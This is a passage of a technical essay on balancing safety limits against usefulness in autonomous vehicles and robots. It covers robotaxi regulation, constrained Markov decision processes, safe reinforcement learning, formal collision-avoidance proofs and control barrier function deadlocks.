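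San Francisco wants the state to go further and require emergency plans that companies test with city agencies and update as their fleets grow, because it argues that the risk to the whole system rises with the number of vehicles. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the current rulemaking should address, because its cars handled the vast majority of dark signals successfully and it had already made improvements. The success rate at individual junctions is a weak answer to the city's concern about many failures happening at once. The improvements address that concern better, but at the March hearing the company declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

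*NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) warned that an automated vehicle that cannot interact safely with first responders is a danger to the public. The agency called companies to meetings by the end of that month to propose solutions. Leaders of emergency services had told it that driverless fleets, and Waymo's in particular, were "backsliding". The agency's call to action puts pressure on companies but does not limit how long a car may block a fire engine.

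China is writing its response into a mandatory national standard. The industry ministry put a final draft out for comment until 24 June 2026, according to Lexis China's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026). S&P Global's *Mainland China drafts mandatory safety standards for autonomous driving systems* gives 1 July 2027 as the planned starting date. The standard covers Level 3 vehicles, in which a human must take over on request, and Level 4 vehicles. According to 王, a company may use remote assistance, but the car must not depend on it to drive. If the connection becomes unstable or the assistants fail to respond, the car has to handle the situation itself, for example by slowing down and stopping safely at the side of the road.

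That requirement addresses the reported cause in Wuhan, which may not have been the real one. It would also have mattered in San Francisco, where cars waited at junctions for remote staff to reply. But it leaves each car to find its own place to stop. If a hundred cars lost their connection on the same elevated road, they could all comply and still block traffic if there wasn't enough room at the side.

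## Setting a risk limit and a utility minimum together

A robotaxi at a dark junction can cross, wait or pull over, and a hospital robot with a failing sensor can carry on, slow down or stop. Each choice affects risk, service and which situations come up next. Judging one choice at a time doesn't show whether a system can keep its risk below a cap and its usefulness above a floor over a whole day. There is a standard mathematical model for sequences of such choices, and engineers can use it to discover, before they build anything, that a pair of limits can't both be met.

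### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process describes a system that chooses repeatedly under uncertainty. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) illustrates it with a robot on a grid of six squares. The *states* are the squares. Each state offers some *actions*, and the probability that an action leads to any given state is known. From one square, the robot can head east or southeast. If it heads east, it reaches the next square with probability 0.6 and stays where it was with probability 0.4. Designers attach numbers to the states and actions to track whatever they care about, such as deliveries, energy or visits to a dangerous square.

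"Markov" means the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. If a motor fails more often after a long climb, the state has to include the motor's temperature.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. Given a policy, one can calculate the expected value of every number in the model. In the ordinary theory, the best policy is the one with the highest total of a single number. Designers can include safety by subtracting a penalty for harm from that number, but they must decide how many deliveries an injury is worth.

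A *constrained* Markov decision process keeps the two quantities apart. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject is the standard reference. The problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{utility}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{harm}] \le h_{\max}.$$

The mirror problem minimises expected harm subject to a floor on expected utility. Solving either problem shows whether a harm cap and a utility floor are compatible. They are compatible if the highest expected utility under the cap reaches the floor or, equivalently, if the lowest expected harm achievable at or above the floor is within the cap.

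### Three actions and two limits

Suppose a hospital robot with a damaged sensor has three options, with these invented figures:

| Action | Utility (deliveries per hour) | Hazard (units of 0.00001 per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10 | 4 |
| Reduced mode | 6 | 1 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

The hospital wants the average hazard to be at most 2. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the shares of time that the robot spends continuing, in reduced mode and stopped. The problem is then

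$$\max\; 10x + 6y \quad \text{subject to} \quad 4x + y \le 2, \quad x + y + z = 1, \quad x, y, z \ge 0.$$

If the robot alternates between continuing and stopping, it can continue for half the time and average 5 deliveries an hour. If it stays in reduced mode, it averages 6 and leaves one unit of the hazard allowance unused. Each hour of continuing instead of running in reduced mode adds 3 units of hazard and 4 deliveries, so the robot can use the spare unit to continue for a third of the time. If it spends the rest in reduced mode, it averages $10/3 + 6 \times 2/3 = 7.33$ deliveries an hour.

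No cleverer schedule can beat this. For each of the three actions,

$$\text{utility} \le \tfrac{14}{3} + \tfrac{4}{3} \times \text{hazard}.$$

Any mixture of the actions satisfies the same inequality, so an average hazard of 2 allows an average utility of at most $14/3 + 8/3 = 7.33$. The robot can therefore meet a floor of 7, and needs to continue only a quarter of the time to do so, at an average hazard of 1.75. To meet a floor of 8, it would have to continue half the time, at an average hazard of 2.5, which exceeds the cap.

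The factor $4/3$ is the shadow price, or dual price, of the cap. Raising the cap from 2 to 2.1 would allow about 0.13 more deliveries an hour. The shadow price depends on the cap's level. Below a cap of 1, each extra unit of hazard allows 6 more deliveries, because it lets the robot leave its stopped state. Above a cap of 4, the shadow price is zero, because the robot can already continue all the time.

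Knowing the right penalty weight for hazard is not enough to find the right policy. If the robot scores each action by its utility minus $4/3$ of its hazard, continuing and reduced mode both score 4.67. A robot that maximised only this score could continue all day at twice the permitted hazard. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) warns more generally that a policy can be optimal under the right penalty weight without solving the constrained problem.

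The best utility also depends on how the hospital interprets the cap and on what stopping does:

| Cap on hazard | Best utility if the cap applies to the average | Best utility if it applies at every moment | Best utility under an average cap if stopping has hazard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 | No policy meets the cap |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 7.33 | 6 | 7.33 |
| 2.5 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

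If risk is capped at 2 at every moment, the robot is never allowed to continue, so its utility is at most 6 and it cannot meet even the floor of 7. The average cap allows more deliveries because risk can reach twice the limit in some hours. In the best mix, the robot continues for a third of the time, and that third carries two-thirds of the total risk. The lower risk in other hours does not protect people who are in the corridor only while the robot continues.

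The average can also hide differences between robots. *A Measure-Theoretic Formulation of Behavioral Systems* (2026) notes that a constrained problem always has a best solution that mixes finitely many deterministic policies. A hospital group could therefore let a third of its robots always continue and keep the others in reduced mode. The fleet would average 7.33 deliveries at a hazard of 2, but some wards would permanently have a robot with a hazard of 4.

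Now suppose that stopping has a hazard of 3, perhaps because a stationary robot blocks beds. The best policy under an average cap of 2 stays the same, since it never stops. But the robot can no longer stop without exceeding a cap that applies at every moment. No policy now has an average hazard below 1, so the robot cannot meet an average cap of 0.5, which it could previously meet by stopping half the time.

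*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a nuclear inspection robot with a similar choice of modes. It patrols normally, slows down when the radiation dose passes one threshold, and halts in place when the dose passes a higher one. Someone may then have to retrieve it by hand, so stopping the robot creates another hazard if that means sending a person into the radiation.

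### Linear programs for larger models

The three-action example has a single state, so the robot can choose its time shares freely. In a larger model, its actions affect how often it finds itself in each state. Altman showed that the constrained problem is still a linear program, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts. The unknowns are the shares of time $x(s,a)$ that the system spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. For long-run averages, in a system that can get from any state to any other, the program is

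$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} u(s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} h(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le h_{\max}, \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a) = 1,$$

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s'.$$

Here $u$ and $h$ are the utility and hazard of each choice, and $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state. The last line, a balance condition, requires the system to enter each state as often as it leaves it.

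Suppose the robot has a 10% chance of breaking during each hour it continues, and a broken robot has a 20% chance of returning to work after each hour of repair. If the robot continues whenever it is working, and it works for a share $p$ of the time, breakdowns and repairs balance in the long run when $0.1p = 0.2(1-p)$, so $p = 2/3$. Continuing then yields an average of 6.67 deliveries an hour, barely more than a reduced mode that never breaks the robot.

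*Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows how to derive a policy from the solution by dividing the share of time spent on each action in a state by the total share of time spent in that state. If the robot spends 20% of its time continuing and 60% in reduced mode while in the working state, the total for that state is 80%, so it should continue with probability 0.20/0.80 = 0.25.

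Much of the research uses discounted totals instead, which let a policy satisfy the cap by postponing harm.

### Chance and tail-risk constraints

Averages also treat frequent minor harm and rare severe harm alike. On a severity scale where a bruise counts as 1 and a life-changing injury as 100, a fleet that causes two bruises every month averages 2 points a month. So does a fleet that causes one life-changing injury in each of two months out of 100 and no harm in the other 98. A cap on expected harm therefore cannot distinguish between the two fleets.

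A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad outcome. If $H$ is the harm in a month, it has the form

$$P(H > b) \le \delta.$$

With $b = 10$ and $\delta = 5\%$, both fleets pass, since Fleet B's harm exceeds 10 points in only 2% of months. Fleet B would still pass if it caused 1,000 points of harm in each of those months, because the constraint limits how often harm exceeds 10 points but not by how much.

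Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, does take this into account. It is the average harm in a chosen share of the worst cases. In the worst 5% of months, Fleet A averages 2 points. Fleet B has two months with 100 points and three with none, so it averages 40, and it would average 400 if the bad months brought 1,000 points each. A CVaR limit of 10 therefore rejects Fleet B. The formula is

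$$\text{CVaR}_{5\%}(H) = \min_z \left( z + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(H - z, 0)]}{0.05} \right),$$

where the best $z$ lies at the boundary between the worst 5% of cases and the rest. This form suits optimisation software, because the program can search for $z$ and the policy together.

A limit on tail risk needs more evidence than a limit on average risk. Ten years of monthly records contain only six months in the worst 5%, and one severe accident could dominate the average of those six. A designer would usually have to rely on a simulation to estimate the tail, where the simulation's errors are hardest to notice.

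The strictest constraint allows no harm. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) argues that an allowance above zero suits battery use or wear, but not collisions with people. Harm scores can't be negative, so an expected harm of zero means that harm has probability zero. That target is coherent in a simulation, where designers decide which events are possible. A machine in a hospital can always meet a situation that its model omits, so a limit of zero there still needs an allowance for such situations.

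### Checking pairs of limits by computer

Probabilistic model checking is an automatic way to answer questions about such models. An engineer describes the states, actions and probabilities and writes the requirement in temporal logic. For the grid robot, the engineer could ask for the highest probability of reaching the goal without first entering the dangerous square. With several objectives, the engineer could ask whether any policy keeps the chance of harm below $p$ and utility above $u$, or what the highest utility is among policies that meet the harm limit.

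Repeating the question for every limit produces a trade-off curve, or Pareto curve, along which improving one quantity means worsening another. For the three-action robot, straight lines connect the corners at hazard 0, 1 and 4, which have utilities of 0, 6 and 10. *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (2021) finds the same shape for a rescue robot that trades distance against the number of fire zones it passes. Three fixed routes form the corners, and the robot can reach the points between them only by choosing randomly.

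The full curve takes a lot of computation for large models. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, introduced a method that approximates it step by step and avoids the size limits of earlier methods based on linear programming. The same idea works by hand in the three-action example. With a penalty of 2 deliveries per unit of hazard, reduced mode has the best score, and no policy can have a utility above $4 + 2 \times \text{hazard}$. With a penalty of 1, continuing is best, and the bound is $6 + \text{hazard}$. Both bounds equal 8 at a hazard of 2, so they don't rule out a floor of 8. The line between the two corners has a slope of $4/3$, and using that as the penalty lowers the bound to 7.33, so no policy can meet a floor of 8 at that hazard.

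Lahijanian, Svorenova and colleagues (2016), in *Resource-Performance Trade-off Analysis for Mobile Robot Design*, computed such a curve for a simulated robot that drives between obstacles. A camera and its software locate the robot accurately but use energy. Without them, it relies on rougher position estimates and may miss its target or hit something. The policy decides at each of 27 waypoints whether to use the camera system. Some of the results for a narrow route were:

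| Schedule | Reaches the target | Collides | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera always on | 100% | 0% | 22,477 |
| Camera on at critical points | 100% | 0% | 8,936 |
| Less camera use | 99.4% | 0.6% | 7,459 |
| Still less | 98.4% | 1.6% | 6,748 |
| Very little | 97.0% | 3.0% | 5,959 |
| Camera always off | 76.9% | 8.7% | 4,396 |

Keeping the camera on all the time wastes energy, since another schedule performs equally well with 60% less. Most of the saving comes from a shorter trip, because with the camera on, the robot waits at each waypoint until its position estimate settles. The power figures imply that the trip takes about 450 seconds with the camera always on and 190 seconds with the other schedule.

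Suppose the designers allow at most a 1% chance of collision and want at least a 99% chance of reaching the target. According to the table, meeting both limits takes about 7,170 joules, with the robot using the 98.4% schedule for 40% of its trips and the 99.4% schedule for the rest. Designers who don't want to mix schedules can use the 99.4% schedule every time for 7,459 joules. In this example, safety and usefulness conflict only when energy is short. If the battery can supply only 7,000 joules, no schedule meets both limits.

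Lahijanian and colleagues simulated 500 trips for each of several schedules and found average performance within 4% of the calculated values. This supports the larger figures in the table better than the smaller ones, because even 500 trips without a collision would show only that the chance of a collision is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. The 0% entries come from a finite number of simulated positions, so they do not prove that a collision is impossible.

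Engineers have used the technique for more than route planning. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, mention checks of the failure rates in safety standards and describe a shift from verifying finished designs to generating policies. Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, modelled a factory cell where a person works beside a robot arm and a welder. One of their sample queries maximises productivity subject to limits on risk and severity. But they evaluated only queries without such limits, and the one that rewarded productivity produced policies with more accidents than one focused on the safety controller.

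The software does not support every combination of requirements. For a mission shared by people and robots, *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) reports that two widely used tools, PRISM and Storm, could not combine the cost of reaching a goal with the chance of success, so the comparison had to use the cost over 20 steps instead. The best policy can also depend on a quirk of the model. In the robot example in *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026), each move comes before the random event that may stop the robot, so the event after the final move never matters and every optimal route ends with a fast step. Engineers should check whether the real machine has the same quirk.

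### Learning within a limit

Designers often don't know how likely each outcome is. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, observes the results and adjusts its policy to earn more reward. A safe version must also keep harm below a limit, but it may have to exceed that limit to learn which actions are harmful.

A common approach, the Lagrangian method, adjusts the penalty per unit of harm as the program learns, raising it while harm exceeds the cap and lowering it otherwise. In the three-action example, a program that always picked the highest score would continue at any penalty below $4/3$ and use reduced mode at penalties between $4/3$ and 6. As the penalty moved up and down around $4/3$, the hazard would jump between 4 and 1, and the program would spend part of its training well over the cap. Practical programs change their policies more gradually, but overshooting is still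 a familiar problem. *CSPO* (2026) therefore measures how often a program exceeds the cap in the later part of training, how quickly it gets back within the cap, and how much reward it keeps meanwhile.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026) compared seven safe-learning methods on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. A Lagrangian method called PPOLag stayed within the harm limit in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, but earned the highest reward of any safe policy in only two. P3O earned the highest safe reward in eight, but stayed within the limit in only 71%. A program that ignored harm stayed within the limit in 12%.

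These figures describe fully trained policies. Tomilin and colleagues also tracked four methods during training on a task in which a simulated humanoid had to stay below a speed limit. All four met the harm limit by the end, but three exceeded it while learning, and P3O overshot it by more than 100% on average. Violations like these could hurt people if the robot learned in a hospital corridor instead of a simulator.

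When Tomilin and colleagues varied the limit for PPOLag, tightening it reduced reward far more than loosening it by the same amount increased reward. The three-action robot shows the same pattern at a cap of 1, where allowing one more unit of hazard adds 1.33 deliveries and allowing one less removes 6. Designers who have some freedom to set the cap should therefore find where the curve of utility against the cap bends before they choose a value.

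Under a limit of zero harm, many programs become too cautious to be useful. Wagner and colleagues compared their own method, SB-TRPO, with ten others on tasks that included steering a robot to a goal among hazards:

| Method | Average reward | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | −1.5 | 86% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 68% |
| CUP | 7.2 | 15% |

Reward here mainly measures progress towards the goal, so a robot that stayed put would score about zero. CPO scored lower than that and still broke the limit in one run out of seven.

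Wagner and colleagues trace this caution to CPO's recovery step. When no policy close to the current one meets the limit, CPO ignores reward and reduces harm as fast as it can. For example, a robot that hasn't yet learned to cross a busy corridor safely can reduce harm fastest by staying out of it, but then it never learns to cross. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only part of the possible reduction in harm (75% in these tests), which leaves room to learn a safe crossing. Its 32% failure rate on this task is still far too high for a machine near people, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

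High reward can also be a sign that a system has broken its safety limits. In one test in *CAPSULE* (2026), a Lagrangian method achieved higher reward than the competing methods because it violated the safety constraints. Ranking the methods by reward alone would have placed it too high.

Theory gives some idea of what strict compliance costs. Liu and Li (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, compare a program that may return a policy slightly over the cap with one whose final policy must not exceed it at all. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bounds on the number of learning episodes are

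$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2 \zeta^2},$$

for $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$. The number $\zeta$ describes how much room the cap leaves above the safest policy. If stopping has hazard 3 instead of 0, the three-action robot's lowest possible hazard rises from 0 to 1. This halves its room under a cap of 2 and makes the second bound four times as large. A dangerous stop can thus make a safe policy harder to learn, even if that policy never uses it.

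Other work tries to limit violations during learning. The algorithm in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has an initial estimation phase during which violations can occur, but their total is bounded. With high probability, every later policy it tries is safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) instead places a filter between the learning program and the machine. If the filter blocks only unsafe actions, the program can eventually perform as well as one trained directly under hard constraints. Much of the difficulty then lies in building the filter, which must recognise states that are safe now but lead to unsafe ones. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) also distinguishes between satisfying the constraints now and being able to keep satisfying them.

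### When no policy meets both limits

If the hospital insists on a cap of 2 and a floor of 8, the software can only report that no policy satisfies both. The hospital could raise the cap to 2.5, lower the floor to 7.33, or ask the engineers for a better robot. For example, if reduced mode managed 7 deliveries an hour at the same hazard, the best mix would average exactly 8. If none of these options is acceptable, the hospital should not use the robot for this job.

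Lahijanian and colleagues let the designer choose a point on the curve, which is reasonable when the choice is between battery life and punctuality. Raising a cap on injuries is different, because those who accept the extra risk may not bear it themselves. The operator benefits from more deliveries and, if able to raise the cap alone, would face the pressure towards the safety boundary that Rasmussen described. The decision should therefore involve those exposed to the risk, or a regulator who acts for them. The hospital is better placed to decide whether to lower the floor, since it knows which deliveries can wait and whether nurses can take over. Designers can help with both decisions by publishing the curve and the rate at which utility trades against risk at the current cap, which would show what each concession would gain.

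A disruption can make compatible limits incompatible within seconds, leaving no time to consult anyone. Suppose a fault disables the reduced mode of the robot whose hazard is 3 when stopped. It can now only stop or continue at hazard 4, and both options exceed the cap of 2. Under a rule that minimises harm, it stops. Over a two-hour repair, this lowers the chance of harm by 1 in 50,000 compared with continuing, but loses 20 deliveries.

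Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the hazard figure for stopping includes. If it already counts the harm to patients whose medicines arrive late, the 20 deliveries add only convenience, and the case for stopping is strong. If it counts only blocked beds, continuing may be safer overall. The hospital needs to settle this in advance and write down which limit can be broken, for how long, and who can overrule the robot.

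Otherwise the algorithm's designers will have settled it by default. CPO's recovery step gives reducing harm absolute priority until the policy is back within the cap. SB-TRPO's idealised version converges to the lowest achievable harm, even when that is above zero, and then to the highest reward available at that level. A program with a fixed penalty for harm would, in this example, continue unless the penalty for one unit of hazard outweighs the value of 10 deliveries.

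## Proving that a moving robot is safe and still reaches its goal

Markov decision processes need a probability for every outcome, and nobody has reliable figures for how a hurried porter will push a trolley. Engineers can instead assume limits, such as a top speed for anything that moves near the robot, and prove that the robot never causes a collision while those limits hold. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved this for robots that drive forward along curves, in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*. A robot that never moves would also meet this safety condition, so they also proved that a robot following their rules can still reach a goal.

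Their models combine the software's decisions, made at separate moments, with the robot's continuous motion. For a model $\alpha$, $[\alpha]G$ means that $G$ holds after every possible run, and $\langle\alpha\rangle G$ means that at least one run leads to $G$. The theorem prover KeYmaera checked the proofs. The parameters are symbols rather than fixed numbers, so a single proof covers robots with any brakes and any motor.

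### Stopping before a collision

Under *static safety*, the robot never hits a stationary obstacle. *Passive safety* deals with moving obstacles and requires the robot to be at rest if a collision occurs. The robot may accelerate or choose a new curve only if its distance $d$ to every obstacle satisfies

$$d > \frac{v^2}{2b} + \frac{Vv}{b} + \varepsilon\left(1+\frac{A}{b}\right)\left(v + V + \frac{A\varepsilon}{2}\right).$$

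Here $v$ is the robot's speed, $V$ the top speed of obstacles, $b$ the robot's braking power, $A$ its maximum acceleration and $\varepsilon$ the longest time between two decisions. Suppose both speeds are 1 metre per second, and the robot can brake or accelerate at 1 metre per second squared and makes a decision at least every 0.05 seconds.

| Term | What it covers | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| $v^2/2b$ | The robot's braking distance | 0.50 m |
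| $Vv/b$ | The obstacle's approach while the robot brakes | 1.00 m |
| The rest | Movement before the next decision, and the extra braking if the robot has sped up meanwhile | 0.20 m |

The robot therefore needs 1.70 metres of room. If it has less, it must brake or stay where it is. (A table in the paper gives 0.61 metres for this case, but that repeats its figure for stationary obstacles.)

The proof uses induction to show that, while the robot moves, its distance from obstacles always exceeds the sum of the first two terms, which is the minimum it needs to brake to a halt. This condition holds at the start, when the robot is at rest. Braking preserves it because the required distance shrinks at least as fast as the available distance. Accelerating preserves it because the robot may accelerate only if it will still have enough room to stop at the next decision. The condition therefore holds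 after every decision.

These margins can make a robot much less useful. At 25 centimetres from a door frame, the robot in the example could drive at 0.61 metres per second if nothing else moved. With $V$ set to 1 metre per second, it must slow to 0.13, and with $V$ above about 2.5, it is not allowed to start at all. This happens because the formula assumes that even the door frame could move at speed $V$. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved a version that gives each obstacle its own top speed, so a door frame counts as stationary. Other versions add margins for measurement errors and weak brakes. On a slippery floor that halves the braking power, the 1.70 metres increase to 3.30.

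Passive safety leaves out what happens once the robot has stopped. Mitsch and colleagues warn that it lets a robot "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places", where someone who comes round a corner can't avoid it. *Passive friendly safety* adds room for the obstacle to stop:

$$\frac{V^2}{2b_o} + \tau V,$$

where $b_o$ is the obstacle's braking power and $\tau$ its reaction time. For a porter who reacts within half a second and slows by 1 metre per second every second, this adds 1 metre, which brings the total to 2.70.

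The added distance helps only if the porter brakes. It would not have protected the robot from the simulated stretchers that filled a corridor and never slowed down. Both definitions also cover only collisions, so they don't account for a patient whose bed can't get past. Similarly, a robotaxi that has stopped in front of an ambulance counts as passively safe even while it blocks the way.

### Proofs that the robot can arrive

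The simplest proof of progress in the paper concerns a robot on a straight line with no obstacles. It must stop within a goal region of length $2\Delta$. Mitsch and colleagues proved that at least one run enters the region and that no run overshoots it, provided the robot approaches at a speed $V_g$ low enough that

$$V_g\varepsilon + \frac{V_g^2}{2b} < 2\Delta.$$

At half a metre per second, with the brakes and decision time used above, the region must be longer than 15 centimetres. The theorem guarantees that the robot can reach the goal while following the safety rules, but not that it will, because the model also lets it stay parked.

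A deadline makes the claim stronger. In another model, the controller may no longer brake or wait without a reason, and every run ends in the goal region on time if the deadline exceeds

$$\frac{V_g - v}{A} + \frac{D}{V_g} + \frac{V_g}{b} + \varepsilon,$$

where $D$ is the distance to the region. These terms cover speeding up, driving there, stopping, and one decision delay. From rest, 10 metres away, the robot needs 21.05 seconds.

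Other traffic makes progress much harder to prove, because an obstacle that can move freely could block every path the robot tries. The proof for an intersection therefore assumes that the other vehicle never turns back and never drops below a minimum speed. Without a minimum speed, the other vehicle could stop permanently, and no deadline would be long enough to guarantee that the robot gets through. If the other vehicle is 5 metres from the crossing point and its minimum speed is 0.1 metres per second, the robot may have to wait 50 seconds, and then needs about 2 more to cover its own 2 metres.

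The safety proofs assume only a maximum speed for obstacles, but the intersection proof also assumes a minimum. A hospital can enforce a maximum speed for trolleys more easily than a minimum, because someone may leave a trolley standing in the corridor.

### Barriers, goals and getting stuck

Control theorists have a more general method, which computes a safe command many times a second. It uses a function $h$ of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The command must satisfy

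$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Let $h$ be the distance to a wall in metres and let $\alpha(h)$ be $h$ per second. The robot may then approach at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, at half a metre per second from half a metre away, and not at all when it touches the wall. If every safe state has a command that satisfies the condition, $h$ is a *control barrier function*. A smooth enough controller that always uses such commands never leaves the safe set.

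A *control Lyapunov function* $L$ measures how far the system is from its goal. It is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and in every other state some command makes it shrink at a required rate $\gamma(L)$. A common controller combines the two functions by solving a small optimisation problem at each moment:

$$\min_{u,\,s}\; \|u\|^2 + p s^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dL}{dt} \le -\gamma(L) + s, \qquad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h).$$

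The solution is the smallest command $u$ that keeps the robot safe and, as far as possible, moves it towards the goal. The slack $s$ lets the robot fall short on progress, with a penalty set by $p$. The safety constraint has no slack, so the robot makes less progress whenever progress conflicts with safety.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) showed in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that this compromise can leave a robot permanently stuck. In their example, the goal is at $(0,0)$ and a round obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred at $(0,3)$. The distance measure, $L = 3x_1^2 + \tfrac12 x_2^2$, weights sideways distance six times as heavily as forward distance. A robot approaching from above stops at $(0, 4.5)$, on the opposite side of the obstacle from its goal.

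The robot gets stuck because going around the obstacle would first increase $L$. At the sticking point $L$ is 10.13, and sliding half a unit sideways along the obstacle would raise it to 10.49. If $L$ weighted both directions equally, the same slide would lower it to 9.87, and any small nudge would start the robot moving around the obstacle. Raising the penalty $p$ doesn't help, because no safe command at the sticking point reduces $L$. Nearby robots also drift towards this point, and in the simulation even one that started at $(4,4)$, well to the side, failed to reach the goal.

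To keep the robot from getting stuck, Reis and colleagues rotate the distance measure while it moves. An extra constraint keeps the direction in which $L$ falls from pointing straight into the obstacle. With these changes, all the simulated robots that had previously got stuck reached the goal.

#### How far better design can help

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies safety filters, which change an ordinary controller's command as little as the barrier condition allows. It shows that even if the ordinary controller always reaches its goal, the filtered one can stop elsewhere, circle endlessly or move away without limit. The unwanted stopping points all lie on the boundary of the safe set, and choosing a different barrier function for the same set does not move them.

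For movement in a plane around a bounded obstacle, Mestres and colleagues found that the number of unwanted stopping points is always odd, equal to $2l - 1$ for some whole number $l$. Of these points, $l$ are saddles. A robot comes to rest at a saddle only if it arrives along an exceptional path. In the best case, $l$ is 1 and the only unwanted stopping point is a saddle.

At least one stopping point must remain because some starting points lead the robot round the left of a pillar and others round the right. If the robot's commands vary smoothly with its position, a line must divide the two groups, and a robot that starts exactly on that line passes the pillar on neither side. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, therefore try to remove only the stopping points that attract robots from all around. They adjust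 the ordinary controller and the filter together on simulated runs. In their experiments, this removed such points and kept the robot safe, but the method covers only systems with linear equations.

Safety margins can also block a route that is physically open. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Unicycle Navigation Among Multiple Obstacles Under Bounded Disturbances*, calculated when this happens to a robot that wind or wheel slip can push off course at a speed of up to $\delta$. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the radii of two obstacles, including clearance, the robot cannot pass between them unless their centres are at least

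$$\tfrac12\left(\kappa + \sqrt{\kappa^2 + 4(r_1+r_2)^2}\right), \qquad \kappa = \frac{4\delta}{\gamma},$$

apart, where $\gamma$ sets how quickly the robot may approach an obstacle. With radii of half a metre, a disturbance of 0.1 metres per second and $\gamma$ equal to 1 per second, the centres must be 1.22 metres apart, although 1 metre would be enough without the disturbance. A robot that heads for a narrower gap can wait in front of it indefinitely. Singh and colleagues trained a program to set a temporary goal that leads the robot round the obstacles instead. The safety constraints stay the same, so a bad temporary goal can waste time but can't cause a collision while the optimisation has a solution. They showed by simulation, not by proof, that this avoids the deadlock.

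All these controllers use only information about the robot's immediate surroundings. *Exact Signed-Distance Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski Operations for Safe Navigation* (2026) calls deadlocks "inevitable" for a local method like this and recommends pairing it with a planner that uses the whole map. The results from the simulated hospital corridor support this advice, since the controller that could enter a side room did far better than those that could only retreat.

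#### Robots that wait for each other

Two robots at a crossing can also get stuck because each one yields to the other. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) uses a central controller with a table of numbers that sets how strongly each robot should yield to each other robot. If one robot has precedence over all the rest, and every robot's own controller would drive it forward from rest, a standstill cannot last because the optimisation would give at least one robot a positive acceleration.

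The table sets preferences for which robot crosses first, but the robots can cross in a different order. In a simulation with two robots, the one with precedence stopped 10 metres before the crossing, and the other went first. When the failed robot stopped inside the crossing instead, the other waited at the edge. Waiting prevents a collision, but the second robot can't cross until someone removes the first, whatever the preferences are.

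Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026), in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, manage without a central controller or any communication. Each robot keeps to its path and changes only its speed, based on the movements it can sense nearby. An internal number records whether it tends to speed up or slow down. In simplified form, a small difference $z$ between two robots' tendencies develops as

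$$\tau\frac{dz}{dt} = (k - \rho)\,z,$$

where $\rho$ is the rate at which the tendencies fade, $\tau$ sets the pace and $k$ grows as the conflict becomes more urgent. While $k$ is below $\rho$, differences die out and both robots keep their normal speed. Once $k$ exceeds $\rho$, the smallest difference grows, so one robot pulls ahead and the other drops back.

Sinhmar and colleagues proved that this method prevents collisions, deadlock and livelock, in which robots keep adjusting without getting anywhere. The proof holds only if every robot follows the method, speed changes alone can resolve the conflict, and the paths don't meet head-on. It doesn't cover a robot that meets an oncoming bed in a narrow corridor, because their paths meet head-on and the method doesn't control the bed.

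### States from which both limits can last

A barrier function protects the safe set, but the optimisation treats progress as optional. To require a minimum of usefulness as well, one can ask from which states a system could keep both limits for ever. Viability theory, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed, calls this set of states the *viability kernel*:

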